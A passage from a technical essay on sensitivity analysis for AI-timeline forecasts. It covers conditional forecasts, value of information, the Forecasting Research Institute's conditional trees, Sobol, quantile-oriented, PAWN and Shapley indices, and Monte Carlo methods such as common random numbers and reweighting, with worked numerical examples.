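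Kokotajlo, who helped build the model, was unsure in December 2025 that reaching the milestone early should go with fast progress afterwards. He thought progress might also be extremely fast if the milestone came later, because companies would have accumulated vast amounts of computing power by then. His argument would weaken the link between early arrival and fast progress, or even reverse it.

Some knock-on effects don't require correlated inputs, because the model's formula produces them. A user of the model's website found that switching the growth of time horizons from superexponential to exponential lengthened the wait between the Automated Coder and superintelligence from 2.7 years to over four, even though this parameter is supposed to affect only the first stage. The wait appears to depend mainly on when the Automated Coder arrives, since the model's computing power grows more slowly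 in later years. Reaching the Automated Coder at almost the same late date by a different route, with a present doubling time of 9.5 months, gave the same wait of four years and two months. The model applies effects like this automatically when an analyst changes one input, but she has to adjust any correlated inputs herself.

Changing one estimate can change what another means. With Kokotajlo's parameters, the model predicted that the Automated Coder would arrive in 2029. Replacing superexponential growth with exponential growth delayed it to 2034, and using the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent data brought the exponential version back to 2030. Both results keep his other parameters fixed, but he doubted that they should be, particularly the time horizon an Automated Coder needs.

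His doubt follows from the argument that an AI better than humans at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. Anyone who expects such an AI and still prefers exponential growth needs a different definition of "horizon", and the old requirement may not apply under that definition. At four months per doubling, lowering the requirement from ten years to one would make the exponential date 13 months earlier. The five-year delay correctly describes what the program does when one setting changes, but it may not describe the forecast of anyone who believes in exponential growth.

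### Conditional forecasts

Many timeline forecasts come from judgement and have no formula in which to change an input. Kokotajlo, who adjusts his own model's output by judgement, listed what would change his mind. For example, he would take AI revenue growing at least fourfold in 2026 as evidence for earlier arrival, and revenue at most doubling as evidence for later arrival. To turn such a statement into a sensitivity analysis, the forecaster has to say how much the forecast would shift. She can do this with a conditional forecast, giving one arrival distribution for a high value of a component and another for a low value.

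Learning about a component can change the forecast even if the component isn't in the model, provided it is correlated with an input that is. In Rabitti's minimal example, the output is the product of two inputs, but a third input that is correlated with the second still has non-zero importance on most measures. Shapley effects, which divide the uncertainty among correlated inputs, can also give such an input a share. Suppose, in the two-factor example with independent factors, that revenue growth has a correlation of −0.5 with the logarithm of months per doubling and none with doublings needed. Learning that revenue growth is one standard deviation above expectations then lowers the median arrival time from 60 months to 46. Setting revenue growth higher would not change the median, because the formula doesn't contain it.

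Conditional forecasts have to average to the unconditional one. If q is the chance that some event happens, and p₁ and p₀ are the chances of arrival by a given date with and without the event, the overall chance is

p = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀

In the two-factor example, months per doubling is equally likely to be above or below 5. The chance of arrival within 60 months is 83% if months per doubling is below 5 and 17% if it is above, and these average to 50%. For arrival within 27 months, the chances are about 20% in the first case and 0.1% in the second, which average to 10%.

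As with mixtures, the rule applies to probabilities but not to percentiles. The conditional medians are about 40 and 90 months, and their average is 65, while the overall median is 60. A forecaster who thinks in dates can use a weaker check: each overall percentile must lie between the two conditional ones. If her median is 2031 and she would move it earlier whichever way the event turned out, her median should already be earlier than 2031.

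### Value of information

A large difference between p₁ and p₀ matters less if the event is very unlikely. Value of information accounts for both the size of the update and its probability. It starts from entropy, a measure of how uncertain a yes-or-no question is:

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when the chance is 50% and zero when the answer is certain. The value of information of an event is the average amount by which learning its outcome reduces this uncertainty:

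value of information = H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2028, which has an entropy of 0.881 bits. She thinks revenue has a 40% chance of quadrupling this year, and would move her estimate to 45% if it did and 20% if it didn't. The value of information is 0.881 − 0.4 × 0.993 − 0.6 × 0.722 = 0.051 bits, or 5.8% of her uncertainty. A breakthrough with a 2% chance of happening would move her to 90%, and she would be at 28.8% without it. The breakthrough would cause a much bigger update, but its value of information is only 0.023 bits, or 2.7% of her uncertainty.

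Statisticians call this quantity mutual information. It is zero only if the two questions are independent, so it measures any kind of dependence, including kinds that a correlation would miss. In the two-factor example, learning whether months per doubling is above or below its median removes 35% of the uncertainty about whether arrival happens within 60 months, while learning the same about the number of doublings needed removes 8%. For arrival within 27 months, the figures are 22% and 9%.

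Value of information describes learning only. An event can be an excellent warning sign even if causing or preventing it would change nothing.

### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute used this measure to find good questions about AI risk. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate short-term forecasts. The outcome they studied was AI causing human extinction by 2100, but the same method would work for an arrival date.

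In interviews of about an hour, each person named events that would change their forecast a lot and were at least 10% likely by some nearer year, often 2030, 2050 or 2070. Each event became a branching point in a tree, with an updated forecast on the branch where it happens. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to resolve. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. For a longer survey, the researchers then chose 13 questions, two of them from a forecasting platform. The superforecasters were to spend around 20 minutes per question, and 11 experts answered three or six questions each.

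Respondents estimated the chance of each event and the chance of extinction if it happened. The table shows group averages. "Update" is the chance of extinction given the event divided by the original chance of extinction. "Score" is the value of information as a share of the respondent's uncertainty.

| Event | Superforecasters: chance, update, score | Experts: chance, update, score |
|---|---|---|
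| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 16%, 13x, 3.55% | 37%, 1.9x, 1.26% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years before 2030 | 33%, 2.5x, 1.68% | 17%, 1.2x, 0.64% |
| By 2050, developers shut down a costly AI that seeks power | 38%, 2.4x, 1.59% | 54%, 1.4x, 3.00% |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence before 2040 | 53%, 1.0x, 0.14% | 60%, 1.4x, 4.19% |
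| No AI by 2070 is both generally capable and aligned with human aims | 34%, 0.8x, 0.37% | 46%, 1.5x, 14.71% |

The superforecasters tended to give higher scores to questions about concrete harm. They gave their highest score, 6.34%, to a question the experts did not see, about AI unintentionally killing over a million people by 2050 and the world failing to respond effectively. A supplementary survey tested popular questions from forecasting platforms. Among questions resolving in 2030, those from the interviews scored on average nine times as high as those from the platforms (p = 0.025). Among questions resolving later, they scored eleven times as high, but that difference was not statistically significant.

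The ranking of individual questions is much less secure. McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two questions' average scores. Most of the 3.55% in the first row of the table comes from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Since 0.5% of 10% is 0.05%, the event accounted for half of this person's total extinction risk. That gives a score of 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. This person's view may be sensible, but it shouldn't be attributed to the group.

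### When the conditionals don't add up

People often give incoherent answers because they consider each branch separately. A typical mistake is to update on good news but not on its absence. The forecaster at 30% might say she would move to 45% if revenue quadrupled and stay at 30% if it didn't. With a 40% chance of quadrupling, those branches average 36%, not her current 30%.

An analyst whose estimates conflict must decide which one to discard before she can measure how much revenue matters to her forecast. If her overall 30% and her 45% for one branch are right, the other branch must be 20%, and the value of information is 0.051 bits. If her estimates for both branches are right, her overall forecast should be 36%, and the value of information falls to 0.017 bits, a third as much.

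Some conditional estimates are impossible whatever the estimate for the other branch. An event with a 40% chance can raise a forecast by at most a factor of 2.5, because at that point all the probability of arrival is in the branch where the event happens. If someone gives a 10% chance of arrival by 2028 but 30% if the event occurs, that branch alone contributes 12% (0.4 × 0.3), which is more than the 10% total. The conditional-tree survey checked for this error and asked respondents to revise. It did not ask for the chance of extinction if the event failed to happen, so it could not catch respondents whose answer to that question would have contradicted their other estimates. Even in one-to-one interviews, one participant gave incoherent probabilities for three events, which the researchers left out when averaging the updates.

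Seven superforecasters answered a stricter follow-up survey about four high-scoring questions. They estimated the probability of each of the sixteen combinations of answers, and the probability of extinction under each combination. The probabilities of the combinations had to add up to 100%, and the form showed each person the overall forecast that their answers implied. Their probability of extinction would have risen to 10.7 times its original level if all four events happened and fallen to 0.3 times that level if none did.

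The group's estimate of the chance of extinction came out at 0.94%, compared with 0.25% in the main survey seven months or more earlier. Two people had raised their estimates, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%, either because of events in between or because working through the scenarios changed their minds. Those two changes could raise the average of seven people to only about 0.8%. The rest of the increase probably comes from how the researchers combined the answers, averaging the scenario probabilities and the conditional forecasts separately.

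Averaging each estimate separately across people can make a group's forecast incoherent even when every member's forecast is coherent. Suppose one person gives a scenario a 10% chance and extinction a 1% chance within it, and another gives 1% and 10%. Both put the chance of extinction through that scenario at 0.1%. But the separate averages are both 5.5%, which multiply to about 0.3%. A safer method is to calculate each person's overall forecast first and then average those.

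### Comparing expected updates with real ones

Conditional trees record how far people expect their forecasts to move, but people may react differently when the event occurs. In 2026, researchers began to study actual updates. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) asked eight AI models to propose informative questions about 293 events traded on the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, the researchers compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before it resolved with the average in the 24 hours after. Each question resolves only one way, so this comparison cannot give the value of a single question, but the average over many questions estimates how well a model finds informative ones.

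Market prices passed the averaging check. Across 2,088 resolutions, the average price afterwards was within one percentage point of the price before at every price level. Models had more trouble proposing informative questions. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits per question, compared with 0.007 for a randomly chosen moment and 0.129 for the largest market move in each period, picked with hindsight. Dai and colleagues caution that other news can arrive in the same two days, so a price change may not be due to the proposed question.

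Small differences in wording greatly changed a question's score. For a market on whether stolen Louvre jewels would be returned, one model generated a question about whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another generated one about whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The market moved when police made arrests, so the first question scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, after traders had already adjusted, so the second scored 0.002 bits. In an AI timeline forecast, a question about an official announcement may likewise score low because forecasters learn the substance earlier.

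In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), FutureSearch instructs its AI forecasters to choose subquestions that differ from one another and have high entropy, meaning that their answers are far from certain. A subquestion's entropy limits the value of the information its answer can provide, but high entropy doesn't guarantee that the answer is useful. A fair coin toss, for example, has the most entropy possible for two outcomes but reveals nothing about AI. Choosing different subquestions helps forecasters avoid counting the same evidence twice, as they would if they added up the effects of two correlated answers.

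For AI timelines, the most direct test is to ask the same people again. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel does this, so researchers can track how each expert's views change, which may help separate real updating from noise. An expert who had said in advance how far a revenue figure would move her median could then compare that prediction with the actual change. The institute hopes to make the same comparison in 2030, when the first questions from the conditional trees resolve.

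## Dividing the uncertainty among the estimates

A forecaster with time to research only one sub-estimate may want to know which of them contributes most to the spread of arrival dates. The usual measure is the Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. The first-order index is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if the forecaster learned the true value of one input:

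first-order index = [Var(Y) − E(Var(Y | X))] ÷ Var(Y)

Y is the output, X is the input, and Var(Y | X) is the variance that remains once X is known. E averages this variance over the values X might take.

The calculation is easiest for the two-factor example on a log scale, where months per doubling account for 0.293 of the total variance of 0.393, so that factor's index is about 75% and the other's is about 25%. Learning that a doubling takes exactly 5 months would remove three-quarters of the variance, which halves the standard deviation. The 80% interval would then be half as wide on the log scale, narrowing from 27–134 months to 40–90 months.

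On a logarithmic scale, the two factors add, so their shares of the variance sum to 100%. In months, the factors multiply, and the shares are 71% for months per doubling and 22% for doublings needed. The remaining 7% comes from their interaction, because an extra doubling adds more time when doublings are slow. An input's total index is its own share plus every interaction it takes part in, which gives 78% for months per doubling and 29% for doublings needed. These sum to more than 100% because both include the 7%.

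A forecaster can use the first-order index to decide what to research first and the total index to decide what to ignore. If an input's total index is close to zero, she can fix it at any plausible value and the spread will hardly change. A low first-order index doesn't guarantee this, because the input might still affect the spread through interactions with other inputs.

A complete breakdown has one index for every combination of inputs, or 2^d − 1 indices for d inputs. METR's eight-parameter model would need 255 indices, and the 33-parameter AI Futures Model would need about 8.6 billion, so analysts usually calculate only the first-order and total indices.

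### Importance, not direction or months

Sobol indices, like the other indices below, measure importance. They do not give the direction of an effect or the number of months by which a change would move the forecast. If a forecaster restates months per doubling as doublings per year, a higher value means earlier arrival instead of later, but the index stays the same because each figure determines the other. Cutting the median months per doubling by 20% shortens the wait at every percentile but leaves both factors' Sobol indices unchanged. To find such shifts, the analyst has to rerun the model or use the quantile-sensitivity identity.

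The indices also depend on how uncertain the forecaster claims to be, so an overconfident forecaster can make an important estimate look irrelevant. Lifland and Jurkovic's April 2025 model treated the 10% rate of acceleration as exact. The rate's Sobol index is therefore zero, even though halving the rate would delay superexponential arrival by more than a year.

### Why variance suits arrival dates badly

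Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a few very late arrivals can dominate it. In the two-factor example, the latest tenth of runs contribute 65% of the variance in months, and the earliest tenth contribute 11%. An input can therefore get a high index mainly because it affects how late the latest runs arrive. The problem is worse in forecasts with longer tails, such as Lifland's December 2025 forecast, whose 90th percentile was 2085.

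If AI never arrives in some runs, the variance of the arrival date is undefined. The analyst can assign those runs a distant cut-off date, but each estimate's share of the variance then depends on the date chosen. Suppose the two-factor example includes a 1% chance that a barrier permanently prevents arrival. If the analyst records "never" as 50 years, uncertainty about whether the barrier exists accounts for 52% of the variance. If she records it as 100 years, the share is 83%. In both cases, the possibility of a barrier delays the 10th percentile by only about three days.

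Taking logarithms reduces the influence of the tail, because a change from 30 years to 60 then counts as much as a change from one year to two. It still cannot handle runs with no arrival date.

The analyst can include runs with no arrival date by ranking all the runs from earliest to latest, with those runs tied for last place, and measuring the variance of the ranks. In *Fighting the Curse of Sparsity*, Plischke and Borgonovo (2020) use a similar idea for outputs spread over orders of magnitude. They use the output's cumulative distribution to replace each value with a number between 0 and 1.

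Another option is to analyse whether the milestone arrives by a given date, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. This also works when the milestone never arrives in some runs. The table compares the first-order indices for these choices in the two-factor example.

| Output analysed | Months per doubling | Doublings needed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months to arrival | 71% | 22% | 7% |
| Logarithm of months | 75% | 25% | 0% |
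| Rank | 73% | 24% | 3% |
| Arrival within 60 months, yes or no | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| Arrival within 27 months, yes or no | 45% | 11% | 44% |

Arrival within 27 months has the largest interaction because it usually requires both factors to be fairly low. The yes-or-no version discards a lot of information, since it counts an arrival in 3 months the same as one in 26, but it is still a natural choice for someone who must be ready by a fixed date.

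### Pinball loss and quantile-oriented indices

Fort, Klein and Rachdi argue in *New sensitivity analysis subordinated to a contrast* (2013) that the sensitivity index should match the quantity the analyst wants to estimate. The mean is the single number with the lowest average squared error, and the variance is the error that remains. A Sobol index therefore measures how much the squared error of the best estimate would fall, on average, if the analyst learned the value of an input. To study a percentile, Fort and colleagues replace squared error with the pinball loss, whose average is lowest at that percentile.

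For the 10th percentile, this loss is 0.1 for every month that arrival comes after the stated date and 0.9 for every month that it comes before. If the forecaster says 27 months, the loss is 1 for an arrival at 37 months and 9 for an arrival at 17 months. Moving the stated date one month later lowers the loss by 0.1 in each run that arrives after it and raises the loss by 0.9 in each run that arrives before it. These changes balance when nine times as many runs arrive after the date as before it, which is true at the 10th percentile. For any other percentile α, as a fraction, the weights are α for late arrivals and 1 − α for early ones.

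The quantile-oriented index is the share of this loss that learning an input removes:

index = (average loss before learning X − average loss after learning X) ÷ average loss before learning X

In the two-factor example, a forecaster who states the 10th percentile has an average loss of 5.24 months. If she learns the months per doubling, she can state a new 10th percentile that takes this into account, and the average loss falls to 3.28 months. The index is therefore 37%. Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps (2021), in *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis*, derive formulas for lognormal outputs, which give these values for the example:

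| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months per doubling | 37% | 47% | 57% |
| Doublings needed | 8% | 12% | 17% |
| Remainder | 54% | 41% | 26% |

(Rounding makes the first column add up to 99%.)

These shares are not comparable with Sobol indices, because pinball loss grows in proportion to the error instead of its square. On the log scale, learning the months per doubling removes 75% of the variance but only 50% of the pinball loss, at every percentile. Learning the doublings needed removes 14% of the loss, which leaves a remainder of 36% even though the logarithms add without interacting.

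Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps noticed that quantile-oriented indices seem to detect interactions in purely additive models, and wrote that the cause was not yet understood. For bell-shaped quantities, at least, this happens because the loss is proportional to the standard deviation, and standard deviations of independent quantities do not add up as variances do. The remainder in the table is therefore not a reliable measure of interaction. Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps also found that outside additive models a first-order index can exceed the total index, as it does above roughly the 96th percentile for a product of two exponential quantities, which makes it hard to interpret either index as a share of the uncertainty.

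These indices are good at distinguishing inputs that affect early dates from inputs that affect late ones. Fort and colleagues demonstrate this with the difference between two independent quantities that have the same exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare. Each quantity has a Sobol index of 50%. But at the 10th percentile of the difference, these indices are 64% for the quantity being subtracted and only 12% for the other, because very low results come mostly from subtracting a large number.

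A timeline forecast could have the same structure. Suppose a project would take 60 months, plus unforeseen delays and minus time saved by breakthroughs. The delays and savings are both exponentially distributed, with delays averaging 15 months and savings averaging 10.

| | Share of variance | Index at the 10th percentile | Index at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays | 69% | 20% | 74% |
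| Savings | 31% | 51% | 6% |

Delays account for more than twice as much of the variance in the arrival date as savings do. But someone worried about early arrival would do better to study the possible breakthroughs.

Pinball loss reduces the influence of a long tail without removing it. An arrival 100 years after the stated 10th percentile still adds 120 months of loss, and a single run with no arrival makes the average infinite. An analyst with such runs can calculate the index on ranks instead.

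### Distances between percentiles

Kucherenko and Song (2016), in *Quantile based global sensitivity measures*, take a more direct approach by comparing the overall percentile with the percentile once an input's value is known. They average the absolute or squared difference over the input's possible values. In the two-factor example, the average absolute difference at the 10th percentile is 22 months for the months-per-doubling input and 8 months for the doublings-needed input. These averages don't show whether the percentile moves earlier or later, or what effect any particular change would have. Kucherenko and Song also divide each input's average by the sum of the averages, which here gives shares of 73% and 27%.

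For a sum of independent bell-shaped quantities, they prove that the squared version of these shares equals the Sobol indices at the median. In other cases the two can differ greatly. One of their test models adds two products, x₁x₃ + x₂x₄, where x₁ and x₂ average zero. The multipliers x₃ and x₄ have first-order Sobol indices of zero, because learning either one does not change the expected output. But a larger multiplier makes extreme results more extreme, so at very low and very high percentiles the score for x₃ rises almost to that of x₂.

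The choice of measure may make little difference in practice. When Kucherenko and Song analysed the safety of a roof truss with six uncertain inputs, their ranking of the inputs at an extreme percentile matched the Sobol ranking except for two that were almost tied.

Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps find these measures hard to interpret. In the example with two equal exponential quantities, the average absolute difference for the added quantity is the same at every percentile below the median, while its pinball index falls from 31% at the median to 12% at the 10th percentile. This is a good reason to use the pinball index to compare an input's importance across percentiles, although an average distance in months is much easier to explain for a single percentile.

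### Comparing whole distributions

*A simple and efficient method for global sensitivity analysis* (Pianosi and Wagener, 2015) introduces PAWN, which compares entire cumulative distributions, which here give the chance of arrival by each date. The analyst fixes one input at a value, recalculates the distribution and finds the largest gap between the old and new chances of arrival by the same date, called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. She repeats this for other values of the input and takes the mean, median or maximum of the gaps as the input's score.

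In the two-factor example, fixing months per doubling at its 10th percentile of 2.5 raises the chance of arrival within 45 months from 32% to 90%, a gap of 58 percentage points. Fixing the doublings needed at their 10th percentile of 8 produces a largest gap of only 28 points, at about 54 months. Both gaps occur well after the forecast's 10th percentile of 27 months, so the standard PAWN score can reflect changes in the middle of the forecast. An analyst who cares about the early part can restrict the comparison to early dates. PAWN also works when some runs never reach arrival, because the cumulative distribution then levels off below 100%.

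The PAWN score can depend heavily on the analyst's settings. Puy, Lo Piano and Saltelli (2019), in *A sensitivity analysis of the PAWN sensitivity index*, varied the number of model runs, the number of values at which they fixed each input, the random sample and the way they summarised the gaps. One of their test functions has 20 inputs, six of which matter through interactions. Across the settings, the scores of these six overlapped by 75–95% with the scores of inputs that had no influence. With more careful settings, the overlaps were still 35–90%, compared with 4% or less for the total Sobol index.

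PAWN's developers write on the website of SAFE, their sensitivity-analysis toolbox, that the experiments do not fully support such strong conclusions, and they have published their review and code so that others can check. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Saltelli helped introduce the total index used for comparison. A forecaster can reduce the risk by repeating the calculation with different settings and by adding a dummy input that the model ignores. If a real input scores no higher than the dummy, she should check it with another method before dropping it.

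### First for variance, last for the 10th percentile

These measures can give completely different results when the forecast is a mixture of scenarios. In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 20% probability to a fast scenario, in which arrival is equally likely at any time between 12 and 36 months from now, and 80% to a slow one, in which it is equally likely at any time between 48 and 648 months from now. The model has three independent inputs: which scenario is true, the arrival time under the fast scenario, and the arrival time under the slow one.

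The fast scenario has a 20% weight, so the overall 10th percentile is that scenario's median, 24 months. The table shows first-order Sobol indices, quantile-oriented indices, and Kucherenko and Song's average absolute distance.

| Input | Share of variance | Quantile-oriented index at the 10th percentile | Average distance at the 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow arrival time | 47% | 0% | 0 months |
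| Which scenario is true | 41% | 18% | 69 months |
| Fast arrival time | under 0.01% | 2% | 6 months |

Slow arrival time contributes the most to the variance, but learning it would never move the 10th percentile. Learning the fast arrival time would move the 10th percentile to somewhere between 12 and 36 months, even though that estimate contributes almost nothing to the variance.

Browne, Fort and Le Gratiet (2016) proved in *Quantile-oriented sensitivity indices* that the index is zero exactly when learning the input never changes the percentile. Maume-Deschamps gives a stronger condition in lecture slides, that the input and the output are independent. The example contradicts the stronger condition, because slow arrival time has an index of zero at the 10th percentile but still determines the arrival date in 80% of runs.

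### Shapley effects

Sobol indices become hard to interpret when inputs are correlated, because learning one input also reveals something about the others. Shapley effects deal with this using a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. If the forecaster learns the inputs one at a time, the amount of variance each one removes can depend on the order. An input's Shapley effect is the average amount it removes over every possible order, divided by the total variance. The effects are never negative and add up to 100%.

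If the inputs are independent, this splits each interaction equally among the inputs involved. In the two-factor example, measured in months, the interaction is 7%. Each factor gets half, which raises the share for months per doubling from 71% to 74% and the share for doublings needed from 22% to 26%.

With correlated inputs, the order matters much more. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, give formulas for two correlated bell-shaped quantities, which apply to the logarithm of the two-factor example. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms, the shares are:

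| | Variance removed if learned first | Variance removed if learned second | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months per doubling | 87% | 39% | 63% |
| Doublings needed | 61% | 13% | 37% |

The first column contains the first-order Sobol indices, which add up to 148% because both count the information each factor gives about the other. The second column contains the total indices, which add up to 52% because neither counts that information. Learning both factors removes all the variance in either order (87% plus 13%, or 61% plus 39%), so the two factors' averages add up to 100%.

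The equal division is a convention. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) notes that Shapley effects cannot distinguish interaction from dependence between inputs. A forecaster who sees a Shapley effect of 37% for doublings needed therefore cannot tell how much of it comes from the number of doublings itself and how much from that number's correlation with the speed of the doublings.

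Iooss and Prieur also calculate the share that goes to an input the model doesn't use. If the output equals one input, a second input with a correlation of ρ to the first has a Shapley effect of ρ² ÷ 2. In the earlier revenue-growth example, where the correlation with months per doubling is −0.5, revenue growth gets a Shapley effect of 9% on the log scale, and the effect of months per doubling falls from 75% to 65%, although the forecast hasn't changed. An analyst can therefore make an important input look less important by adding indicators correlated with it.

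Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps apply the same averaging to pinball loss. They recommend the resulting quantile-oriented Shapley effects, which leave no unexplained remainder, over the first-order and total indices. With independent factors and the output in months, the effect for months per doubling is 65% at the 10th percentile, 67% at the median and 70% at the 90th, and the number of doublings needed accounts for the rest.

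Averaging over orders can mislead someone who wants to know what would move today's forecast. In the mixture of fast and slow scenarios, the slow arrival time has a quantile-oriented Shapley effect of 41% at the 10th percentile, although learning it first would not move that percentile. The 41% comes from orders in which the forecaster has already learned which scenario is true. If it is the slow one, the 10th percentile jumps from 24 months to 108, and learning the slow arrival time then moves it again. A forecaster who doesn't know which scenario is true and is choosing what to research first should use the first-order index, which is zero.

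## Calculating the shift from simulation runs

Few timeline models have a formula for their percentiles, so an analyst usually has to measure a shift from Monte Carlo runs. She needs a table with one row per run, giving the value drawn for each sub-estimate and the resulting arrival time. Here are four rows from a simulation of the two-factor example:

| Doublings needed | Months per doubling | Months to arrival | Months to arrival after a 20% cut | Weight |
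|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 25 | 20 | 1.56 |
| 15 | 3 | 45 | 36 | 1.36 |
| 12 | 5 | 60 | 48 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 8 | 72 | 57.6 | 0.64 |

The last two columns show two ways to test a cut in the median months per doubling from 5 to 4. The analyst can recalculate every arrival time, or keep the old arrival times and change how much each run counts.

### The standard error of a percentile

Any percentile read from a simulation contains some noise. In 5,000 runs of the example, about 500 should arrive before the true 10th percentile, but by chance this number varies with a standard deviation of √(5,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 21 runs. Around that point, 52 runs arrive per month, so 21 runs too many or too few move the estimated percentile by 21 ÷ 52, or about 0.4 months. In general,

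standard error = √[p × (1 − p) ÷ N] ÷ f

where p is the percentile as a fraction, N is the number of runs and f is the probability of arrival per month at that percentile.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the count of runs | 21 | 35 | 21 |
| Runs arriving per month | 52 | 53 | 10 |
| Standard error in months | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

The sampling error in the 90th percentile is five times that in the 10th because late arrival dates are spread more thinly than early ones. Halving the error in any percentile takes four times as many runs.

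An analyst who doesn't know f can sort the runs by arrival time and read off the 458th and 542nd values, which lie 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the 500th. In the example, this gives a 95% interval of roughly 26.1 to 27.7 months for the 10th percentile.

### Rerunning with the same random draws

The most direct method is to change the sub-estimate and run the model again. If the second simulation uses new random numbers, its noise adds to the first simulation's. The 20% cut moves the 10th percentile 5.4 months earlier, and two independent simulations of 5,000 runs would estimate this shift with a standard error of 0.52 months. For a 2% cut, the true shift is 0.54 months and the standard error is 0.57, so the result could easily have the wrong sign.

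Using the same draws in both simulations removes most of this noise. Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, explain the benefit with the formula for the variance of a difference:

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 × Cov(X, Y)

The covariance is large when X and Y rise and fall together. Then, if the first simulation happens to contain too many early arrivals, so does the second, and most of the error cancels. In the example, the 20% cut shortens every run by exactly 20%, so the standard error of the shift is 20% of 0.4 months, or 0.08 months. Independent simulations would need about 40 times as many runs to reach the same standard error.

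When a change affects some runs more than others, the analyst replaces each run's old value with the value at the same percentile of the new distribution. If she lowers the low end of months per doubling from 2.5 to 2, the new value is 4.47 × (old value ÷ 5)^1.161, which turns 2.5 into 2 and leaves 10 unchanged. The standard error of the shift in the arrival date's 10th percentile is then 0.13 months, compared with 0.55 months when the old and new distributions are simulated independently.

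Glasserman and Yao show that shared draws work best when the output responds to the draws in the same direction in both simulations, and when similar inputs give similar outputs. Most timeline models meet the first condition, since slower doublings normally mean later arrival. By contrast, *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers* reports experiments with an inventory model in which shared draws made the two results negatively correlated and so increased the noise.

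Two simulations with the same random seed can still receive different draws. Suppose superexponential runs draw one extra number, for the rate at which doublings get shorter. If a higher weight on superexponential growth makes run 12 superexponential, that run uses an extra number and every later run receives different draws. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in disease models, where it can make a vaccine appear to increase illness. The paper's method gives each random decision its own stream of numbers, which cut the number of simulations needed more than tenfold in some applications. In a timeline model, it is usually enough to draw a value of every sub-estimate for every run before calculating anything, even if some runs never use all of their values.

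Even with shared draws, the effect of a very small change is hard to estimate. *Reliability Sensitivity with Response Gradient* (Au and Cao, 2025) points out that estimating the slope of a probability from two simulations takes more and more runs as the change gets smaller. For the chance of arrival within 27 months, a 20% cut moves nearly 400 of the 5,000 runs across the 27-month mark. A 0.1% cut moves only one or two, and in another simulation it might move none or three.

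### Reweighting the runs

Someone who has the table but not the model can still calculate the effect of a new estimate. Each run gets a weight:

weight = new probability density of the drawn value ÷ old probability density

For the 20% cut, dividing the new lognormal density by the old one gives each run a weight of 0.918 × (5 ÷ months per doubling)^0.763, so runs with faster doublings count for more. To find the new 10th percentile, the analyst sorts the runs by arrival time and adds up their weights from the earliest until she reaches 10% of the total. She reaches it at about 21.5 months, after counting only about 250 of the 5,000 runs.

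Reweighting estimates the shift with a standard error of 0.37 months, more than four times the standard error from rerunning with shared draws. If the model is available and runs quickly, rerunning is better. Reweighting is useful when the model is slow, when the analyst wants to test hundreds of changes, or when the model's builders have published the runs but not the code.

It also makes scenario weights easy to change. To cut the weight on a fast scenario from 0.45 to 0.25, she multiplies the weight of each fast run by 0.25 ÷ 0.45 = 0.56 and the weight of each slow run by 0.75 ÷ 0.55 = 1.36, leaving every run in its original scenario.

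Rerunning and reweighting can give different answers if the sub-estimates are correlated. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5, rerunning with every run's months per doubling cut by 20% gives a median of 48 months, which is the forecast if the factor is set lower. Reweighting also favours runs that need fewer doublings, so it gives a median of 45 months, which is the forecast after learning that the factor is lower.

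### Perturbed-law indices

Sueur, Iooss and Delage (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis Using Perturbed-Law Based Indices for Quantiles*, used reweighting to measure how sensitive percentiles are to an input. ("Law" here means a probability distribution.) The analyst moves the mean of one input by a chosen amount. Many distributions have the new mean, so she takes the one closest to the original, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a bell curve, this is the same curve moved sideways. When the bell curve describes the logarithm of months per doubling, moving it this way gives the change from a median of 5 months to a median of 4.

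If q is the old percentile and q′ is the one read from the weighted runs, the index is

- q′ ÷ q − 1 if the percentile rises
- 1 − q ÷ q′ if it falls

Doubling a percentile therefore scores 1 and halving it scores −1. The 20% cut scores −0.25 at every percentile of the two-factor example. In *An Information Geometry Approach to Robustness Analysis*, Gauchy, Stenger and colleagues (2020) prefer the relative change, (q′ − q) ÷ q. This is −20% here and is much easier to explain.

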